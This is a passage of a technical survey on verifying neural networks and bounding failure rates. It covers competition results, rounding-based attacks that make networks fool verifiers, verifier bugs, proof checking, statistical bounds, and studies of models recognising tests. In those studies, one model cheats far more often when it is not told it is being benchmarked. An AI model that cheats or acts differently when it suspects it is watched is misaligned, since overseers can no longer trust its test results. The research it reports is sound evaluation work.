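| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
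| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems by combining linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It had also won in 2025, when the competition ranked only seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

By design, SuperSimple uses only a gradient search for counterexamples followed by CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, and the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove, so splitting does not account for the whole gap.

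Vibecheck came within 3% of the winning score, with no wrong answers counted against it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines nearly all the techniques above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and its own branch-and-bound solver. The result shows that AI can now write a competitive verifier, but having AI write the code makes the trusted base harder to judge. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas the competition did not require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

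The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting success elsewhere, and the 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a buyer's network. Proposers choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and tool developers can tune their settings for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and several organisers, including Bak, entered their own tools.

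### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can also make the network easier to verify through certified training, which adjusts millions of weights to get tighter bounds but gives up some expressiveness. In the running example, intervals gave an upper bound of 4 although the true maximum was 2. A network that computed ReLU(2·x1) instead would have the same maximum, and intervals would find it exactly, but the network would ignore x2.

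The basic training program draws a box around each training image and uses interval propagation to bound how far each wrong class's score can rise above the right class's score. It then adjusts the network's weights as if these worst cases had occurred. This makes the bounds tight but tends to reduce accuracy a lot. MTL-IBP, the method behind the 2026 figures below, minimises a weighted average of this interval loss and the loss on adversarial examples found by an attack. Putting more weight on the interval loss makes proofs easier but leaves the network less free to fit the data.

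The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated distance. A distance of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

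| Data and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

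Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so accuracy is more than ten percentage points lower even at the smaller distance. At 8/255, a change that is still hard for a person to notice, the standard network misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images, and the verifier can certify only about a third of the test set.

The timeouts complicate the comparison between networks. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every unresolved image were robust, its accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

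The benchmark Relusplitter rewrites a network into one that computes the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes it harder to verify. A proof can therefore fail because of how a network's weights express its function, even when the function satisfies the property being checked.

### From controllers to the limits of scale

Proofs can cover an especially wide range of inputs when a small network steers a physical system. One competition benchmark pairs a quadrotor drone's controller with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number similar to stored energy. If the controller lowers this number at every step, the drone settles at its target, and the verifier tries to prove the decrease for all states in a given region. Kaulen and colleagues report that discarding parts of the region the verifier has already resolved cut the running time of such proofs by over 50%. Another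 benchmark, cersyve, requires a proof over the whole bounded state space that a system which starts in a safe set stays there. Its systems have only two to six state variables. In the drone benchmark, a small network also models the drone's physics, so the proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that this network predicts its motion.

For image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs, proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen examples. Small neighbourhoods are easier to verify because fewer hidden units are unstable. In the running example, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both hidden units are stable, and linear relaxation gives the exact maximum of 2 without splitting. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, which tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves, the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth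 of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Certified accuracy likewise describes only the test images and their neighbourhoods, so a new photograph has no guarantee until a verifier has run on it.

A guarantee for all inputs needs a different property from local robustness. A classifier that uses more than one class cannot give every pair of nearby inputs the same class, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Athavale and colleagues therefore require nearby inputs to receive the same class only when the network's confidence on both is above some threshold. Their tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous method. Verifiers of local robustness handle thousands.

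Parameter counts can be misleading about these limits. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their proposers made them shallow and narrow so that they could be verified. A claim that a network "has been verified" should state its scope and the share of problems that timed out.

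## When a proved property fails in the deployed network

The network that a verifier analyses and the program that a customer runs can come apart at several points between training and use.

### From training code to hardware

The developers of the digit program first write and train their network in a framework such as PyTorch. The network's output depends on the weights and on how the code scales the pixels and pads the edges of the image. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in adding the constants of the last layer. Each of the ten classes should get its own constant, but with a batch of ten images, code that works along the wrong axis gives each image its own constant instead. The result has the right shape, so the program reports no error.

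The developers then export the network to an ONNX file. A common export method runs the program once and records the operations, so the file omits any branch that this run did not take. Programs may also differ in how they interpret the same file. The verifier reads the file with its own code and computes with its own precision and order of operations.

The software that runs the deployed network may merge operations or choose a different multiplication routine for each chip. On a graphics processor, it splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs. *TAO* (2025) mentions libraries that remove this variation, but they are slower and require more engineering effort.

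Wrong padding or a missing branch is an ordinary bug that comparing outputs before and after export will often reveal. Rounding differences arise even when every program works as intended.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that only the even ones. The number 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2^53. The result of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 therefore depends on the order of operations:

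```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1
```

Precision also affects the result. The 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so computing 2^30 + 1 − 2^30 from left to right gives 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds the output that the deployed network actually computes. Many verifiers allow for their own rounding. Interval propagation, for example, can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range always contains the exact value. But if the verifier uses the second order above, it gets a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for the ideal network but excludes the 0 that a deployed network returns when it uses the first order.

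Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness. They also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation, partly because a sum can be computed in so many orders. There are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a unit in the digit program may add 784 numbers.

Researchers tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Such a network behaves normally under the verifier's arithmetic, so the verifier reports the property as proved, but the network violates the property under the deployment machine's arithmetic. All the verifiers were vulnerable. The attacker must control the weights, so the attack matters most to a buyer who relies on a proof about a network from an untrusted supplier.

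### How far rounding matters in ordinary networks

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows this by giving efficient ways to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers. A verifier that computes the exact limit of robustness leaves no margin for rounding, so a more cautious method might seem safe.

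Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested that hope on a method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of distance. Suppose a network scores the digit seven 2 points above the digit one, and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of 5. If the input moves by at most 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so seven still scores higher. The constant usually overstates how much the lead really changes, which leaves some slack.

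Murray searched for false certificates from a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has a formal proof of correctness. Despite the slack, the search found them on all three image classifiers tested, at tiny distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At commonly used distances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, it found none for any test image.

Murray then changed the weights so that very large values cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors on a real machine. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, the search found another image within 0.3 that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced false certificates for 370 images, 7.9% of those certified. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may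 be higher.

For normally trained networks, rounding seems able to invalidate only certificates at distances too small to matter. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from ones that have been tampered with.

### Proofs that account for rounding

One remedy is to avoid floating-point arithmetic. Some processors support only integer arithmetic, and developers convert networks to run on them by storing each value as a whole number of small fixed steps. As long as no sum overflows, adding integers gives the same result in any order. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, translates the exact bit-level behaviour of such a network into a mixed-integer program, so the proof covers the arithmetic the chip performs. The proof applies only to the converted network, which can give different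 answers from the original.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. The method keeps the ideal network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how far the computed scores can differ from the exact ones, for every input within the permitted distance. A larger constant would not work, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In the example above, the lead of 2 would have to exceed 1.5 plus the allowance. The method also checks that no value can overflow.

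Allowing for rounding eliminated few certificates on most models. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's behaviour at higher precision before deployment recovered most of them. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also accounts for rounding. At 32-bit precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image models because its allowance for rounding was too large. Murray's certifier was also more than ten times faster.

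The method covers fully connected networks on hardware that follows the standard rounding rules. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate Python program without such a proof issued the certificates, so anyone relying on them has to trust that program.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can also be wrong about the ideal network because their code contains bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition, in which the verifier Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

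For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues report the following numbers of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so they don't measure only false proofs. Such cases may explain much of the figure for Agate, an early implementation that received no credit for any counterexample. NeuralSAT and nnenum, however, are established tools.

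The counts can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points unless another tool refutes it.

Rounding complicates even checking a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that fell outside the specification by a small tolerance. If the specification allowed a pixel to reach 0.6, a tool could submit an image with that pixel slightly above 0.6. One tool could then correctly prove that no counterexample existed while another got credit for finding one.

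Since 2026 a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and test the result against the output condition. If the output meets the condition exactly, the counterexample refutes any proof of the same property. If it meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute other tools' proofs. This procedure is repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a proof that is right about the ideal network could still count as wrong when the output is very close to the boundary.

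Benchmarks with known answers can expose false proofs without a second verifier. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. For each counterexample, they chose a random altered version of an input and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks on other nearby inputs, so that the usual search for counterexamples would find nothing and the verifier would have to attempt a proof. If the verifier then reports that the network is robust around one of the original inputs, it is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

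The designers also mixed in problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false. Kaulen and colleagues state that all the problems in the 2025 competition version have counterexamples, so that version lacked this safeguard. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks, so it has known answers of both kinds. A tool that passes such tests may still have bugs that these networks do not trigger.

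### Proofs that a small program can check

A more general remedy is to require verifiers to give evidence for each proof they report. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers normally give none, even though these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code.

For linear constraints, the evidence can be a short list of numbers called a Farkas certificate. If the constraints have no solution, there is always a way to multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. In the earlier two-unit network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier must show that no input gives y ≥ 2.5. When both hidden units have non-negative inputs, y = 2·x1, and the certificate consists of the multipliers 1 and 2:

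```
1 × (−2·x1 ≤ −2.5)     a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5
2 × (x1 ≤ 1)           the permitted range of x1
sum:  0 ≤ −0.5
```

Zero is not less than −0.5, so this case contains no counterexample. The other cases work in the same way, with a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2:

| Case | y | Constraints to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5; x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | −x1 + x2 ≤ −2.5; x1 ≤ 1; −x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
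| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ −2.5 | 0 ≤ −2.5 |

A checker can test the multipliers regardless of how the verifier found them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) lists the tests: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand side is below zero. The checker must also confirm that the constraints come from the original network and property, and that the cases cover every possibility.

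Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof production to the Marabou verifier. Marabou records each time it splits a problem into cases and stores a certificate for each final case. On 113 properties of the ACAS Xu networks that Marabou reported as proved, recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million certificates. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed Marabou's answer in each of those 77 cases, taking under 20 seconds for each. However, the researchers had switched off some of Marabou's bounding techniques, and the proofs did not cover its initial simplification of each problem.

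Some of these proofs may have to be long, because a method that produced a short proof for every true property would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shrinks proofs and cuts the time needed to check them by 30% to 88%.

The checker itself may contain errors, but it is small enough for researchers to prove it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) used Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, to prove the correctness of a checker for Marabou's proofs. According to *PICID* (2025), this was the only formally verified checker for such proofs, and it worked only for small networks because it did not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. *PICID* instead translates the proofs into Alethe, a standard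 format for proofs from logic solvers, so that existing checkers can read them.

### What TorchLean checks

All these proofs still concern the ideal network. George and colleagues describe TorchLean, a system that aims to connect the ideal network with the one that runs. Developers define a network once in the proof assistant Lean, and the system uses that definition for training, execution and verification. It can interpret the same network with exact numbers, with ranges, or with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. An outside verifier may propose bounds, but they count as proved only after a checker in Lean recomputes or tests them against the definition.

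| Part of the chain | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The bounds and final property in a submitted certificate | The Lean checker tests them |
| The model of 32-bit arithmetic | Lean proofs relate its core operations to exact arithmetic followed by rounding, except where values overflow or are undefined |
| The match between that model and a real chip | Testing or assumption |
| Fast routines for graphics processors | Testing or assumption |
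| Bounds on functions such as exponentials from the Arb/FLINT library | Trust in the library |

The trusted base also includes Lean's core and, for imported networks, the conversion from ONNX. George and colleagues tried the system on 30 properties of digit classifiers from the verification competition. The methods inside Lean proved at most 6, while an outside verifier produced bounds that would prove 13. Those bounds become TorchLean results only if the Lean checker accepts them. In this experiment the checker used the machine's floating-point arithmetic for speed. Lean cannot prove anything about that arithmetic, so even the 6 proofs depend on trusting it.

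The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is much slower than PyTorch. One stage of the search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with that model, roughly 80,000 times as long. A company would therefore still deploy the network on fast routines outside Lean and would have to show separately that these routines agree with the model closely enough for the proved property to hold.

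## Bounding a failure rate from test results

Tests run the deployed program itself, so their results include the effects of rounding and conversion that a proof about the ideal network leaves out. But they give only an upper bound on how often the program fails on randomly drawn inputs. In the earlier example, 1,000 answers without a leak gave an upper bound of 0.3% on a language model's leak rate.

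### From test counts to a bound

Suppose x of n independent tests fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from the lowest to the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this count. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful responses and define its ends, p_L and p_U, by

```
P(x or more failures in n tests, at rate p_L)  = α/2
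P(x or fewer failures in n tests, at rate p_U) = α/2
```

Here α is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true rate, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The probability of exactly k failures in n tests at failure rate p is C(n,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. Because these probabilities are exact, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any n. For example, ten failures in 10,000 tests give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

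A buyer usually needs only the upper limit, so the whole of α can go into the second equation. With no failures, that equation becomes

```
(1 − p_U)^n = α,   so   p_U = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ 3/n   for α = 0.05
```

For 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. The two-sided version gives 0.12%, so a report should state which one it uses. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises the bound to 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.1%.

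Showing that a system fails often takes far fewer tests than showing that it rarely fails. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a language for describing distributions of prompts, drew independent samples from them and computed intervals of this kind. They found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. Robustness certificates based on majority votes use the same calculation for their statistical step.

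### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a million. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10^10 hours, so seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

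Extrapolating from the progress of debugging does not help much. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once the 23rd bug was removed. Finding that bug would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would hardly ever cause a failure.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million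 hours, joint failures are over 300 times as frequent as independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably show none. A vote among neural networks has the same problem, since networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

The argument is weaker for systems that make few decisions and run quickly in tests. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system with one input a day and a test time of 0.1 seconds would need 1.3 years of testing. Language models are at the other extreme because they answer so many queries. Three million tests may be feasible, but a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day will still fail about once a day. A person or program also has to judge every test answer, which can take longer than producing it.

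### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the user chooses. It lets a classifier answer with a set of classes instead of one, and makes the sets large enough that they omit the right class no more often than that rate.

The split version uses n calibration examples with known answers, which the developers must keep out of training. Each example gets a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right class. For an error rate α, the procedure is

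```
k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up
q = the k-th smallest of the n scores
C(x) = all classes y with 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q
```

and the guarantee is that C(x) contains the right class with probability at least 1 − α. If k is larger than n, the set has to include every class.

Suppose the owner of the digit program wants 80% coverage and has nine calibration images with scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.26, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.90. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8 and q = 0.55, so the set includes every digit with a probability of at least 0.45. If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.48 for 7 and 0.46 for 1, the program answers "1 or 7".

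The guarantee holds because the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. Ignoring ties, the score is at most q exactly when its rank is 8 or lower, which happens with probability 80%. This reasoning works for any network, though a poor network will usually need larger sets.

But the 80% is an average over images. If nine images in ten are clean and have 85% coverage, coverage on the smudged tenth could be as low as 35%, because 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. The owner can calibrate clean and smudged images separately, provided the program can identify which group a new image belongs to. Each group then needs at least 19 examples for 95% coverage. The owner can't calibrate separately for every image, because an image that occurs once has no comparable examples. Without further assumptions, a guarantee for every individual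 input would require prediction sets too large to be useful.

The 80% is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. The coverage an owner actually gets has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with only nine images, and just over one point with 1,000.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that the tests, or calibration examples, are a fair sample of use. The zero-failure bound also assumes that each test adds independent information. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts and has a program reword each one 30 times. If all rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 3,000 clean results amount to 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. For partial dependence, statisticians often divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ the correlation within it. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000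 tests count as about 194, which gives a bound of 1.5%. The tester has to get ρ from elsewhere, because results with no failures contain no information about it.

A model's failure rate can differ between rewordings of the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Sampling one wording thousands of times therefore bounds the failure rate for that wording only.

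The tests must also resemble use. Suppose a model fails on 5% of questions about drug doses and on nothing else, and such questions make up 1% of the tests. Its expected failure rate on the tests is then 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If 20% of real requests are about doses, the failure rate in use is 1%, ten times the stated bound of 0.1%. A tester who knows that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the tests can multiply the bound by c. In this example c is 20, so the corrected bound is 2%. There may be no useful c against attackers, because they concentrate on whatever makes the model fail.

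Choosing what to report after seeing the results also invalidates the guarantee. If a developer runs 3,000 tests on each of 20 versions that all fail 0.1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes every test. Publishing that version's bound as if no others had been tested would be misleading. Dividing α by 20 restores the guarantee for whichever version the developer picks, but a bound of 0.1% then requires about 6,000 tests without a failure.

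A tester who checks the bound after every batch and stops once it looks good has many chances to get a good bound by luck. The tester can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance or by using a confidence sequence, a series of somewhat wider bounds that hold simultaneously at all stopping points. If developers repair a failure that the tests found, they need fresh prompts for the next bound, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

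Finally, somebody has to decide which answers are failures. If a judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of acceptable answers, then the share r that it flags overall and the true failure rate p are related by

```
r = p·s + (1 − p)·f,   so   p = (r − f)/(s − f)
```

Suppose a judge flags 90 of 3,000 answers, or 3%, and human checks have shown that it flags 80% of real failures (s) and 2% of acceptable answers (f). The estimated failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. About 59 of the 90 flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed about eight real failures.

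When failures are rare, small errors in f can change the corrected estimate a lot. If f were 3%, the estimate would be zero, and if f were 1%, it would be 2.5%. The interval for p must therefore include the uncertainty about s and f as well as the sampling error in r. The bound needs correcting even when the judge flags nothing; with s at 80%, the bound from 3,000 tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. No formula can correct for a kind of failure that neither the judge nor the human checkers recognise.

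### Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A model that passes a test once can still fail it when sampled repeatedly. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

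Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. They estimate, for each query, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the value that this probability exceeds for only one query in n.

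Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2.7 (0.2%), and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1.8 (1.7%). Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

The tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, and most measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a smaller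 experiment that counted useful instructions in sampled answers, the average error was 0.17 on the same scale, a factor of 1.5.

These forecasts have no confidence level, so they cannot replace a Clopper–Pearson bound. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the tests, and their experiments extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They could not check forecasts beyond that range because that would have required millions or billions of queries.

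Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of measuring each query's risk by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, draw k answers from the altered model, and compute

```
estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)
```

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of answer x_i under the original and altered models. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around 10^−4.

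The estimate is correct on average, but it can be much too low in a single run if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original gives. The comparison could not test this for the rarest risks, because it left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. The method also requires the model's weights, so outside buyers usually cannot use it.

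### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that the model would treat a request the same way if it came from a real user. Recent models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The experiment measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, so it does not show that they act on that recognition.

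peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured behaviour directly. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

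Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real-world situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A wrong description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may fit with peralice's result, because the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

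Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing its internal signals of that awareness. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some tempting scenarios. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar intervention did not increase self-preserving behaviour in either of the two models tested. Developers therefore need to measure the effect for each model and behaviour, which they do not always do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or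 in which direction.

More tests cannot solve this problem. If every test carried the line that peralice added, 70 cheats in 1,000 runs would give an upper bound of less than 9%, and a million runs at the same rate would bring it close to 7%. The rate without the line would still be 34%. In the earlier correction for a changed distribution, c is infinite because requests without the line never occur in the tests, so the tests give no bound for real use.

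Many developers check whether a model mentions being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that nobody yet gives models certain dangerous tasks outside tests, so the task itself suggests a test.

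To test how a new model behaves in ordinary use, developers can replay real conversations with it before release, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes. This makes the tests more representative and harder for the model to recognise as tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data, because users' conversations are private. A buyer would then have to trust the developer's account of how it drew the sample and counted the failures.

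## Robustness certificates from majority votes

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. A small change to the input can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a large majority proves that no small change can alter the answer. Unlike a bound from random tests, this guarantee can cover an attacker who searches for the one altered image that the classifier gets wrong. A similar argument applies to tampering with training data if the voters are models trained on separate parts of that data.

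### Voting over noisy copies

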